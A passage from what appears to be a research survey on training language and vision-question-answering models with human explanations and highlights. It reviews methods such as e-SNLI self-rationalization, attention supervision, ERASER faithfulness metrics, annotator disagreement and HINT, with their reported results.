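The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.6, which gave the best validation accuracy. In the explain-then-predict design, one network writes an explanation, and a second network predicts the label from that explanation alone. For the last column of the table, the researchers checked the first 100 test pairs by hand.

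| Design | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label only | 84.01% | – |
| Predict, then explain | 83.96% | 34.7% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.71% | 64.3% |

So explanations didn't improve accuracy in either design, and writing them first lowered it by more than two points. They made little difference on other datasets. The predict-then-explain network, trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI without further training, was 57.2% accurate, compared with 57.0% for the network without explanations. It gave correct explanations for only about 2% of the MNLI pairs it labeled correctly.

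Camburu and colleagues argued that shortcuts are much less useful for writing explanations than for choosing labels. A network given only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right but wrote about seven correct explanations. This is good evidence that explaining is harder, but it doesn't show that a network trained to explain will stop using shortcuts for the label. In the predict-then-explain design, the network can predict "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping" and use the premise only when it writes the explanation.

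Writing the explanation first doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because they can affect which explanation the first network writes. In one test pair, the premise describes a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis says a man is eating. A version of the explain-then-predict system wrote that a person "can not be looking at a medical and a book at the same time". This explanation is nonsense, but it has the form of a contradiction, and the second network gave the correct label.

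### CoS-E's ten-point gain

Rajani and colleagues reported that explanations raised the best accuracy on CommonsenseQA by about ten points. Their method, CAGE, gives the classifier an explanation as part of its input:

1. The language model GPT learns from CoS-E to write an explanation, given a question and its answer options but not the correct answer.
2. GPT writes explanations for all the training and test questions.
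3. BERT reads the question, the explanation and one answer option at a time, and learns to score the options.

They also tried giving BERT the human explanations during training and nothing in their place at test time.

| Method | Three options, validation | Three options, test | Five options, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT, earlier best result | – | 54.8% | – |
| BERT without explanations | 63.8% | – | 56.7% |
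| BERT, human explanations in training only | 65.5% | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| BERT with GPT's explanations (CAGE) | 72.6% | 64.7% | 55.7% |

The ten-point gain compares CAGE's 64.7% with a different model's 54.8%. The nearest fair comparison is on the validation questions, where CAGE beat plain BERT by 8.8 points. But CAGE also used a second pretrained model, GPT, whose own knowledge may account for some of that gain. With five answer options, CAGE scored a point lower than plain BERT. Rajani and colleagues found no obvious fault in these explanations, and in many of the questions CAGE got wrong, the explanation contained the correct answer.

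BERT given human explanations only during training scored higher than plain BERT on both versions, by 1.7 and 1.5 points. The 1.7-point gain is 16 of the 950 validation questions.

BERT reached 89.8% accuracy when it also had human explanations at test time, and 84.5% with the explanations but no questions. Rajani and colleagues presented this as an upper limit, because the workers had known the answer and 58% of their explanations contained it. With only explanations that shared no word with any option, accuracy was 67.6%, so the explanations contained some useful information besides the answer, but much less.

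Hase and colleagues later built a similar pipeline from GPT-2 and BERT and tested it on the three-option questions. It scored 63.2%, compared with 67.9% for BERT alone, each with a margin of error of about three points. The original gain therefore seems to have depended on other details of the first experiment as well as the number of options.

### No gain from stronger models

Narang and colleagues used T5, a language model that handles every task by turning one text into another. If the input began with "explain sentiment:" and continued with a film review, they trained the model to output a label followed by a reason, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without the word "explain", they trained it to output only the label. This let them train on any mixture of examples with and without explanations.

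Their largest model, with 11 billion parameters, scored 92.3% on SNLI. They then removed more and more explanations from the training data while keeping all the labels. On both e-SNLI and CoS-E, accuracy stayed about the same even when only 100 explanations were left, so the other explanations had not helped the model choose its answers.

Raters accepted 90% of the model's explanations on e-SNLI, compared with 78% of those written by people. Narang and colleagues cautioned that such a model could be making up explanations that are plausible but not faithful to how it reached its answers.

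Hase and colleagues compared four designs on a smaller T5 and also measured how closely the explanations were tied to the model's answers. They trained an observer model to guess T5's answer $\hat y$ from the input $x$, with and without T5's explanation $\hat e$. An explanation scores 1 if it turns a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise. An explanation that simply repeats the answer would do well on this measure, so they averaged separately over explanations that give away the answer ($k=1$) and those that don't ($k=0$):

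$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the observer guesses correctly from the information after the bar. The table gives LAS in percentage points, and CQA stands for CommonsenseQA. The SNLI models were trained on a tenth of the data.

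| Design | SNLI accuracy | CQA accuracy | SNLI LAS | CQA LAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label only | 88.14% | 68.84% | – | – |
| Label and explanation as separate tasks | 88.44% | 69.26% | −15.8 | −7.1 |
| Label, then an explanation for it | 87.98% | 68.95% | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| Explanation, then label | 87.67% | 66.74% | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| An explanation for every option, then label | 87.69% | 68.84% | 6.7 | 10.3 |
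| Human explanations | – | – | 4.3 | 14.7 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, and training on all of SNLI didn't change this. LAS varied much more. When T5 learned to answer and to explain as separate tasks, its explanations misled the observer about its answers. Its LAS was −15.8, although it was only about −5 with other random seeds.

Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of human explanations in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI reveal the label. They suggested that models may learn this part of an explanation instead of the rest, which would help explain why accuracy didn't improve.

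### Contradictory explanations from one model

In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) looked for pairs of inputs on which the explain-then-predict network from e-SNLI would contradict itself. They took an explanation the network had written and made it contradictory by removing "not" or switching to another label's template. A second network, trained to generate hypotheses from explanations, then proposed a hypothesis that might lead to the altered explanation. They counted a contradiction if the original network wrote that exact explanation when given the same premise and the new hypothesis.

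In one case, the premise was that a man in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that a guy is outside in the snow, the network predicted "entailment" and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For the hypothesis "The guy is outside", it predicted "contradiction" and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The search started from the 9,824 test pairs and found 540 distinct contradictions. In a sample of 100, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, so about 443 of the contradictions were probably realistic, a success rate of 4.5%. Three attempts to find contradictions by hand found none.

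Two contradictory explanations can mean that one of them is unfaithful or that the model reasoned badly. This network predicted the label from the explanation alone, so an unfaithful account of that second step can't be the cause. The network that wrote the explanations was inconsistent about whether snowboarding happens outdoors. It had learned to write general facts, but which fact it wrote depended on small changes in wording.

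### Effects on shortcuts

These studies mostly measured accuracy or the quality of the explanations. Ross, Peters and Marasović tested directly whether self-rationalization makes models rely less on shortcuts. They trained more than 700 models, using two sizes each of BART, GPT-2 and T5, ranging from 140 to 774 million parameters. They used 1,000 to 100,000 training examples from e-SNLI for language inference and 1,000 to 7,598 from ECQA for CommonsenseQA. The models wrote the label before the explanation. Each result is an average over five random seeds for language inference and ten for CommonsenseQA.

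For language inference they had several tests:

- HANS, where high word overlap often points to the wrong label.
- Pairs that people had edited so that the correct label changed.
- SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.
- A hard subset of 333 SNLI test pairs in which known shortcuts point to a wrong label.

They defined the shortcuts for the hard subset as features whose link to a label in the training data was stronger than chance would normally produce ($z > 2$). SNLI had 3,496 such features. High word overlap had a $z$ of 140, and "sleeping" had a $z$ of 81. CommonsenseQA had only 43, and the strongest, "fountain", had a $z$ of 3.5. With values this low, some of the 43 are probably coincidences, so the results on CommonsenseQA are weaker evidence about shortcuts.

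On language inference, explanations made BART and GPT-2 more robust with little training data. With more data, explanations made every model except the larger BART do worse on at least some of the tests. They lowered T5's HANS score at every amount of data, but narrowed the larger T5's gap between easy and hard pairs with at least 5,000 examples. On CommonsenseQA, the larger BART and GPT-2 generally gained, while the other models tended to do worse with the full training set. Most gains on the hard questions were about as large as their standard errors.

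Larger models generally benefited more than smaller ones of the same family. This didn't hold across families, and each family had only two sizes, so the pattern is weak evidence of what would happen in models hundreds of times larger.

The tests also gave inconsistent results. Across all the settings, the correlation between the effect on HANS and the effect on the edited pairs was only 0.27. A study that used only one of them could have reached a different conclusion about the same models.

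### Shuffled explanations and explanations of wrong answers

The gains with little data might have had nothing to do with the content of the explanations, since any extra writing task could keep a model from overfitting. To check this, Ross and colleagues shuffled the explanations in e-SNLI so that each sentence pair had one written for a different pair. The table shows how many points accuracy changed with 1,000 training examples, compared with training on labels alone.

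| Model | Hard subset, real | Hard subset, shuffled | HANS, real | HANS, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART, smaller | +1.4 | −4.4 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| BART, larger | +2.0 | −2.5 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| GPT-2, smaller | +3.6 | 0.0 | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| T5, larger | −0.4 | −2.6 | −1.1 | +3.0 |

On the hard subset, all four models did better with real explanations than with shuffled ones, so the content mattered. But a shuffled explanation is often wrong for its example and may fit a different label, so it can hurt a model in a way that leaving out explanations would not. Training on labels alone is a fairer comparison, and real explanations beat it by 2.0 points in the larger BART, with a standard error of 0.9 points. That gain is about seven of the 333 pairs.

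On HANS, by contrast, two of the four models did better with shuffled explanations than with real ones. Without explanations, all four scored between 50% and 53%, when guessing gives 50%, so with 1,000 examples they had barely moved beyond the word-overlap rule.

ECQA made it possible to compare explanations of correct answers with explanations of wrong ones. For a question about where to get a dog if you don't have one, the explanation of the correct answer is that a pet store sells animals, and the explanation of the wrong answers includes the fact that a rug is a floor covering and not a shop. With 1,000 examples, explanations of the correct answer raised the larger BART's accuracy on the hard questions from 49.0% to 51.2%. Explanations of the wrong answers lowered it to 45.3%, and a paragraph that combined both kinds lowered it to 47.3%. Explanations of the wrong answers also hurt the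 smaller BART and the larger T5, though the smaller GPT-2 improved slightly.

This is surprising, because knowing why the alternatives fail seems like it would expose a shortcut. Ross and colleagues suggest that these explanations may be less useful because they are mostly about something other than the correct answer. They are also about twice as long, averaging 60 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 29. To rule out length as the cause, Ross and colleagues cut the longer explanations off at 96 tokens, and the harm remained. But that limit doesn't shorten a typical explanation of 60 tokens, so length may still have played a part.

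### Supervising attention

In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) trained BERT to give more weight to the words people had used in their e-SNLI explanations, without training it to write anything. Earlier attempts to use these explanations had mostly failed to improve accuracy, including one that retrieved relevant explanations from the training data.

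BERT classifies a text from a special marker at the start. In each layer, several attention heads determine how much information the marker takes from each word. Let $e_i$ be 1 if word $i$ is in the rationale and 0 otherwise. The target weights $d_i$ divide the attention equally among the rationale's words, and the training loss penalizes departures from them:

$$d_i = \frac{e_i}{\sum_k e_k}, \qquad L = L_{\text{NLI}} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_{hi}-d_i\right)^2$$

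Here $L_{\text{NLI}}$ is the ordinary loss on the label, $a_{hi}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to word $i$, and $H$ is the number of heads under supervision. Suppose the premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera", the hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping in his bed", and the explanation is that a dog can't be sleeping while he swims. The four matching words are "dog" in each sentence, "swims" in the premise and "sleeping" in the hypothesis, so each has a target of 1/4 and every other word has a target of zero.

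Supervising three heads in the last layer worked best. The table gives averages over 25 random seeds, after training on all of SNLI.

| Test | BERT | With attention supervision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 89.77% | 90.17% |
| SNLI, hard for a hypothesis-only classifier | 79.36% | 80.15% |
| MNLI, same kinds of text as its training data | 72.28% | 73.19% |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 72.52% | 73.36% |
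| HANS | 56.83% | 58.42% |
| ANLI (pairs written to fool models) | 31.81% | 31.41% |

The improvements on SNLI and MNLI were statistically significant, but the one on HANS was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. As a control, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target weights among the words of each sentence. Accuracy then fell below that of ordinary BERT, to 89.50% on SNLI and 78.84% on the hard pairs, so the gains depended on which words people had chosen.

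These gains came with about 550,000 training examples, more than five times as many as in the largest self-rationalization runs, where explanations tended to hurt. One likely reason for the difference is that attention weights help to produce the label, whereas a self-rationalizing model writes its explanation after the label. Supervising all 12 heads also raised the share of BERT's attention on the premise and the marker after it from 23% to 51%, which should make it harder for the model to rely on giveaway words in the hypothesis.

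However, the difference in accuracy between the full SNLI test and the hard pairs shrank only from 10.4 points to 10.0. DeBERTa, a stronger model, gained just 0.1 points on SNLI. For comparison, Stacey and colleagues rebuilt LIREx, a system of four models that writes an explanation for every possible label. Their version gained one point on SNLI but lost 0.85 points on MNLI.

They also compared the two kinds of rationale in e-SNLI. On validation data, highlights raised accuracy by 0.52 points, words taken from the written explanations raised it by 0.46, and both together raised it by 0.57. The method uses a written explanation only as a list of words to look for in the input, so the explanation becomes another highlight.

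## How good human highlights are as supervision, from 2020

A training method that pushes a model toward highlighted words assumes that those words are enough to decide the label. If it also pushes the model away from all other words, it assumes that the highlights include all the evidence. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) made both assumptions easier to check by putting seven datasets with human highlights into one format and proposing standard measures for them.

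| Dataset | Task | Share of text highlighted | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence Inference | Find how a treatment affected an outcome in a clinical trial | 1.3% | – |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from a Wikipedia article | 6.6% | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | Tell positive from negative reviews | 9.4% | 0.71 |
| MultiRC | Judge a proposed answer to a question about a passage | 17.4% | 0.73 |
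| FEVER | Judge whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim | 20.0% | 0.85 |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question about everyday life | 26.6% | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Natural language inference | 27.3% | 0.74 |

Agreement between annotators is measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figures look good, but those for film reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI are inflated because DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included their own. The FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents.

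Annotators can also agree on a highlight that misses much of the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark all the evidence in some of the film reviews. These highlights covered 19.1% of the text, whereas the original highlights in the validation data covered 7.5%. For the clinical trials, the share rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. The original highlights therefore seem to miss more than half of the evidence.

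In e-SNLI, the instructions made the position of a highlight reveal part of the label, whatever the highlighted words mean. For neutral pairs, annotators could only highlight words in the hypothesis, while for contradictions they had to highlight words in both sentences.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

To measure whether a highlight supports a prediction, DeYoung and colleagues compare the model's confidence on three versions of the text. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class $j$ on the full text $x$. If $r$ is the highlight alone and $x \setminus r$ is the text without it, then

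$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

Suppose the probability is 0.9 on the full text, 0.8 on the highlight alone and 0.3 on the text without the highlight. Sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A good highlight has low sufficiency, because the probability drops little when the model is given only the highlight, and high comprehensiveness, because the probability drops a lot when the highlight is removed. The text without the highlight is the same as a contrast example from 2007, but here it is used to test a model rather than train one.

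DeYoung and colleagues designed the measures for highlights that a model produces. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) applied them to human highlights in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. Their datasets were film reviews, FEVER, MultiRC, e-SNLI, SST (short excerpts from film reviews) and WikiAttack (comments by Wikipedia editors, some containing personal attacks).

Human highlights did not do especially well. When RoBERTa saw only the highlights on e-SNLI, its confidence fell by 0.23 on average and its accuracy also fell. On MultiRC, confidence fell by 0.15 but accuracy rose. Confidence fell by almost the same amount on SST, but there accuracy fell too, so sufficiency, which measures the change in confidence, is a poor guide to whether a model can still answer correctly. Judging by accuracy, Carton and colleagues rated the highlights as strong for film reviews, FEVER and MultiRC,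 mixed for e-SNLI, and poor for SST and WikiAttack. Comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5, so RoBERTa often kept much of its confidence without any of the highlighted evidence.

### The model's share in the score

The same highlights scored very differently with different models. On five of the six datasets, human highlights had worse sufficiency with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or a random forest, two much simpler and less accurate models. One reason is that if a model's confidence is already low on the full text, it can't drop much when the model is given only the highlights. On SST, the logistic regression often gave its predicted class a probability of only 0.5 to 0.7.

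A model's default answer also affects the sufficiency score. For a WikiAttack comment without an attack, the correct highlight is empty. RoBERTa predicts "no attack" when given no text, so the empty highlight gets an excellent score.

Carton and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each drop in confidence with the drop the model shows on an empty input, $\varnothing$. In the notation above, and with higher values better for both measures, their correction is

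$$\text{normalized sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{m(x)_j - m(r)_j}{m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j}, \qquad \text{normalized comprehensiveness} = \frac{m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j}{m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j}$$

with both limited to the range from 0 to 1. In the example, suppose the model gives the class a probability of 0.2 on an empty input. Normalized sufficiency is then 1 − 0.1/0.7 = 0.86, and normalized comprehensiveness is 0.6/0.7, also 0.86. If the model gives the class 0.8 on an empty input, normalized sufficiency is 1 − 0.1/0.1 = 0. The highlight looked nearly sufficient before, but the model would have been just as confident with no text.

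After the correction, highlights for harmless WikiAttack comments scored barely better than an empty input. In FEVER, a difference in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims mostly disappeared, so it had come from the model's default. A similar difference between positive and negative film reviews remained. The corrected scores were still unstable, changing from one pass through the training data to the next even after accuracy had settled.

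### Reading a low score

Sometimes a low score means the highlight is poor. One FEVER claim is that *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked the sentence "It was released on July 1, 1997" but not the sentence before it, which contains the album's name. RoBERTa's confidence dropped almost to zero when it was given only the highlight. In a WikiAttack comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one. Removing the marked insult made no difference because the other was still there.

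In other cases the highlight is fine and the model is relying on something else. In one e-SNLI example, a man sits on a couch in the premise and is lying down on it in the hypothesis. The annotator marked the two verbs, but RoBERTa's confidence dropped sharply when it was given only those words. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model, which had apparently not learned that sitting rules out lying down. Highlights like these are the most valuable for correcting shortcuts, because they mark evidence that the model doesn't yet use.

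A third possibility is that the fragment is unlike anything the model saw in training, since "sits laying" is not a sentence. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, tested BERT on highlights in two formats, one with all other words deleted and one with each of them replaced by a blank marker. The highlights were identical, but accuracy was lower with the markers on all three datasets. The difference almost vanished when BERT had also trained on such fragments. The score of a model without that training therefore partly measures how it reacts to unfamiliar input.

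Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this weakness in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They added a second model that recognizes when the input is a fragment and outputs whatever probability gives the best score. On film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for highlights based on attention, and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words. Predictions and highlights for complete reviews stayed the same.

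*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) added sufficiency and comprehensiveness to the training loss, along with a term for matching human highlights. It reports gains over earlier methods of 11% on e-SNLI and 3% on CoS-E in a combined score. Because training directly optimized parts of that score, the gains are weak evidence that the models use better reasons.

Sufficiency also doesn't identify the highlights worth training on. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four small language models on 14 tasks, with and without a loss term that pulls attention toward the highlights. The extra term improved average results on six to eight of the tasks, depending on the model, but the gain had no significant correlation with a dataset's average sufficiency. The models were usually more accurate on the tenth of examples with the worst sufficiency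 than on the tenth with the best. This is probably partly because a model can only lose a lot of confidence in the right label when it sees only the highlights if it had a lot to begin with.

In one of these tasks, recognizing sentences that contain an argument, models tend to take a shortcut by learning the vocabulary of particular topics. Highlights raised BERT's F-score by 14% on topics that were not in the training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics. But the other three models showed no consistent benefit on either, and each result is an average of only three runs.

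### Missing words and extra words

Carton, Kanoria and Tan studied what makes a highlight useful for training by deleting random words from human highlights in MultiRC or adding random words from the rest of the passage. BERT got 74% of the answers right from the original highlights alone, compared with 68% from the full passage.

Highlights lost their advantage over the full passage once about 40% of the highlighted words were missing. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On FEVER and e-SNLI, a highlight apparently had to keep more than 90% of its words to help at all.

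The earlier study by Carton and colleagues, which also deleted random words from highlights, helps explain why tasks differ. In film reviews, the remaining words usually still supported the prediction because reviewers repeat their opinions. In MultiRC and e-SNLI, the highlighted words depended more on one another, as with the album title and its release date. An annotator who stops early therefore does little harm to a film review's highlight, but can make one useless for a question that requires two facts.

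Even complete human highlights can mislead a model. BERT got 26% of MultiRC examples wrong from the highlight, but it would have got 27% of those right from the full passage. Highlights therefore caused a mistake in about 7% of all examples, while they corrected a mistake in about 13%.

### Changing the training to suit the highlights

Carton and colleagues started from a standard design with two copies of BERT. The first learns from human highlights to select words, and the second predicts the label from the selected words, with all others hidden. They tried four changes:

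- **A higher price for missing words.** Leaving out a highlighted word costs more than including an extra one.
- **Whole sentences.** On MultiRC and FEVER, where people had highlighted sentences, the first BERT selects sentences as well.
- **Tags.** The second BERT sees the full text with each word tagged as selected or not selected.
- **Selective training.** The first BERT ignores any human highlight from which the second can't predict the correct label.

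For the first change, let $a_i$ be 1 if a person highlighted word $i$ and 0 otherwise, let $\hat a_i$ be the model's estimate, and let $\ell$ be the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction. With $n$ words, training minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda a_i)\,\ell(a_i, \hat a_i)$$

With $\lambda = 4$, an error on a highlighted word counts five times as much as an error on any other word.

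| Dataset | Plain BERT | Standard highlight model | With the best changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

On two of the three datasets, training with highlights in the standard way gave worse results than training without them. The changes brought a clear gain on MultiRC and a small one on FEVER, but the gain on e-SNLI was not statistically significant. On MultiRC, the first BERT found 78.4% of the highlighted words, up from 52.9%. The last column shows the best result from 72 combinations of settings (36 for e-SNLI), so some of the improvement may be due to luck.

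Selective training was the only change that didn't help. It made no difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets. Carton and colleagues suspect it left too little training data. It also discards highlights whose evidence the model can't yet use, like the one for the man on the couch.

The study measured accuracy only on ordinary test data, and some of the changes that raised accuracy could increase reliance on shortcuts. With tags, the second BERT receives the full text, including any shortcut outside the highlight, and nothing forces it to use the tags. The study also found extra words fairly harmless, but it tested this with words picked at random. An annotator who marks too much will tend to include names and set phrases that occur beside the real evidence, and these are more likely than random words to be shortcuts.

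### Careless annotators and different reasons

Annotators often mark different words for the same label, as the film-review annotators of 2007 had already done, and some of this disagreement comes from carelessness. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) had crowd workers highlight words in CoS-E questions and SST reviews, and warned them that answers with nothing marked would be rejected. About 17% of the CoS-E answers were still empty when workers needed an approval rate above 80% on earlier jobs, compared with about 1.7% when they needed at least 95%. Even with the stricter requirement, some workers marked only the first word or a random selection of words.

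The wording of the task also affected careful workers' highlights. Highlights were shortest when Chiang and Lee asked for words whose removal would make the worker less confident in the answer. They were longer when the example answers showed complete phrases. So a model trained on highlights partly learns how the instructions were phrased.

Hate speech is a harder case, because people disagree about the labels too. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had three workers label each of 20,148 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Agreement was 0.46, on a scale like the one above, and all three workers chose different labels for 919 posts. Two or three workers, not always those who had chosen the majority label, then highlighted words that could justify it. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) later calculated in *Disagreeing Rationales* that agreement on these highlights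 was 0.49. It was 0.62 for a similar set of Brazilian comments highlighted by two experts.

Many HateXplain labels may be wrong, and training a model on highlights that justify wrong labels also teaches it wrong reasons. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), the predictions of a model trained on the dataset differed from 597 of 1,922 test labels, and two researchers found problems with 335 of those labels, or 17% of the test set. They reviewed only the posts where the prediction and the label differed. This may have inclined them to favor the model's predictions, but it also means they could not find errors that the model had learned to reproduce.

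Other disagreements are legitimate, because different reasons can each be enough to justify the same label. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes an annotator who judged the claim that a girl was learning a new program with her parents' involvement. The annotator rejected it against a text because the girl was playing, and against a picture because her parents were absent. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) reports that people who reason in the same way usually agree on the label, but that the reverse holds less often.

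Telling real disagreement from mistakes takes extra work. For VariErrNLI, a set of about 500 sentence pairs described in *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026), four annotators wrote 1,933 explanations, one for each label they considered possible. In a second round, they judged whether the labels and explanations were valid. The labels they rejected are probably mistakes, and the rest are probably real alternatives. The large highlight datasets had no second round of this kind.

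### Merging highlights into one training signal

Most training methods need a single highlight per example, so highlights from several annotators have to be combined. Suppose a post contains three insults, each enough to make it offensive, and each of three annotators marks a different one. A majority vote keeps only words that at least two people marked, so it keeps nothing, and the model learns that none of the insults matters. The union keeps all three, but it would also keep words that one annotator had clicked at random, which a majority vote would drop.

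Mathew and colleagues averaged the highlights, so that each word's target depended on how many people marked it, and trained BERT's attention to match. Accuracy rose only from 69.0% to 69.8%. To test whether the model treated a group's name as a sign of abuse, they measured how well it separated normal posts that mention a group from abusive posts that don't. The score, which gives extra weight to the groups with the worst results, rose from 0.709 to 0.745. Training on averaged highlights seems to have somewhat reduced BERT's reliance on this shortcut, even though its attention matched the human highlights less closely than before.

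Muscato and colleagues directly compared ways of merging highlights. The table gives results for a BERT model with attention supervision. "Match" measures how closely the model's probabilities follow the shares of annotators who chose each label. In the last row, the model was also trained on those shares instead of the majority label.

| Highlights | HateXplain, accuracy | HateXplain, match | Brazilian, accuracy | Brazilian, match |
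| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 69.6% | 64.4% | 90.4% | 87.7% |
| Union | 67.4% | 69.2% | 89.7% | 87.7% |
| Randomly sampled words | 65.9% | 67.6% | 90.4% | 88.0% |
| Averaged | 68.7% | 70.2% | 89.6% | 88.6% |

Muscato and colleagues found that majority highlights gave the best accuracy on HateXplain, while union and averaged highlights better reflected how divided people were. On the Brazilian comments, where annotators agreed more, the choice of highlights made little difference, and randomly chosen words worked as well as the majority highlights, much as random sentences had helped on film reviews. They used a single random seed, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

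Kamp and colleagues found that highlighting every word that any HateXplain annotator marked mostly helped their models more than highlighting only the words that all the annotators marked. This fits the finding from MultiRC that leaving out needed words does more harm than including extra ones.

The way highlights are merged also affects whose reasons are kept. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, collected highlights from six groups of annotators, balanced by age and ethnicity, and found systematic differences between the groups. The attributions of 16 language models agreed best with the highlights of older and white annotators. A majority vote can remove all of a smaller group's highlights, and a method that treats unmarked words as irrelevant then trains the model to ignore those words. The union is safer for such a method because it keeps every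 word that any annotator marked.

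## Tests of whether guided explanations change what a model uses, 2019–2023

Good highlights help only if training on them changes which features a model uses. Between 2019 and 2023 several groups tested whether it does, starting with visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers a question about a photograph. A model can often guess the answer from the question alone. In one VQA dataset, about 40% of the questions beginning with "what sport" had the answer "tennis", so a model could do fairly well on them without using the photograph.

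VQA-CP tests for this shortcut by rearranging the dataset so that the most common answers to a type of question differ between the training and test data. For example, the most common answer to "what sport" might be "tennis" in training but "volleyball" in testing. UpDn, a standard model at the time, scored about 63% on the ordinary dataset and 40% on VQA-CP.

### Training on human attention maps

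Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to make UpDn use the photograph by training it on human attention maps, which highlight parts of an image. People had made the maps by sharpening parts of blurred photographs until they could answer a question about each one. Maps existed for only about 6% of the dataset.

UpDn divides a photograph into regions, most of which contain one object. HINT, the new method, gives each region $k$ two scores:

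$$s_k = \frac{E_{\text{in}}(k)}{E_{\text{in}}(k)+E_{\text{out}}(k)}, \qquad \alpha_k = \sum_i \frac{\partial o}{\partial P_{k,i}}$$

The human score $s_k$ compares the average value of the attention map inside the region, $E_{\text{in}}$, with the average outside it, $E_{\text{out}}$. The network's score $\alpha_k$ is an input gradient. It adds up the slopes of the correct answer's score $o$ with respect to the region's features $P_{k,i}$. Since the two scores have different scales, HINT compares only how they rank the regions:

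$$L = \sum_{(r',\,r)\in S} \left|\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_{r}\right| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

The set $S$ contains every pair of regions that the network and people rank in opposite orders, and $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss. If the question is what color the bananas are, and the gradient is larger for a nearby produce stand than for the bananas, that pair adds to the loss.

HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%, while training UpDn's attention weights to match the human attention maps left accuracy at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that the layers after the attention step can still produce an answer without using the image. When they hid image regions one at a time, the change in the answer's score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

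In a related experiment on image captions, people found the HINT model's attributions more reasonable than the ordinary model's in 49.9% of cases and less reasonable in 33.1%.

Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a model can link the right object to the right answer and still choose a wrong one. Asked what a man was eating, UpDn answered "hot dog", which was common in training, although its score for "banana" did depend on the banana in the picture. Their method finds the object $v^*$ that matters most for the correct answer $a^*$, and then penalizes wrong answers for depending on it:

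$$L_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a\in B} w(a)\left(\mathcal{S}(a,v^*)-\mathcal{S}(a^*,v^*)\right)$$

The set $B$ contains up to five wrong answers that the model ranks above the correct one, and $\mathcal{S}$ is again a gradient score. The weight $w(a)$ is small for answers that mean nearly the same as the correct one, such as "cattle" for "cow".

The self-critical method reached 49.2% on VQA-CP with attention maps and 49.5% using only the nouns from written explanations. It reached 48.5% without human rationales, by treating any object named in the question or answer as important. These automatically chosen objects included little more than half of those identified by the human rationales, so most of the gain didn't depend on human rationales.

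Most of the gain came from yes-or-no questions. HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on these from 45.2% to 67.3%, while accuracy on counting questions fell slightly and accuracy on all other questions rose only from 43.0% to 45.9%. UpDn's original accuracy on yes-or-no questions was below chance, so merely removing its bias toward the answer that was common in training would have improved it.

### Random maps work as well

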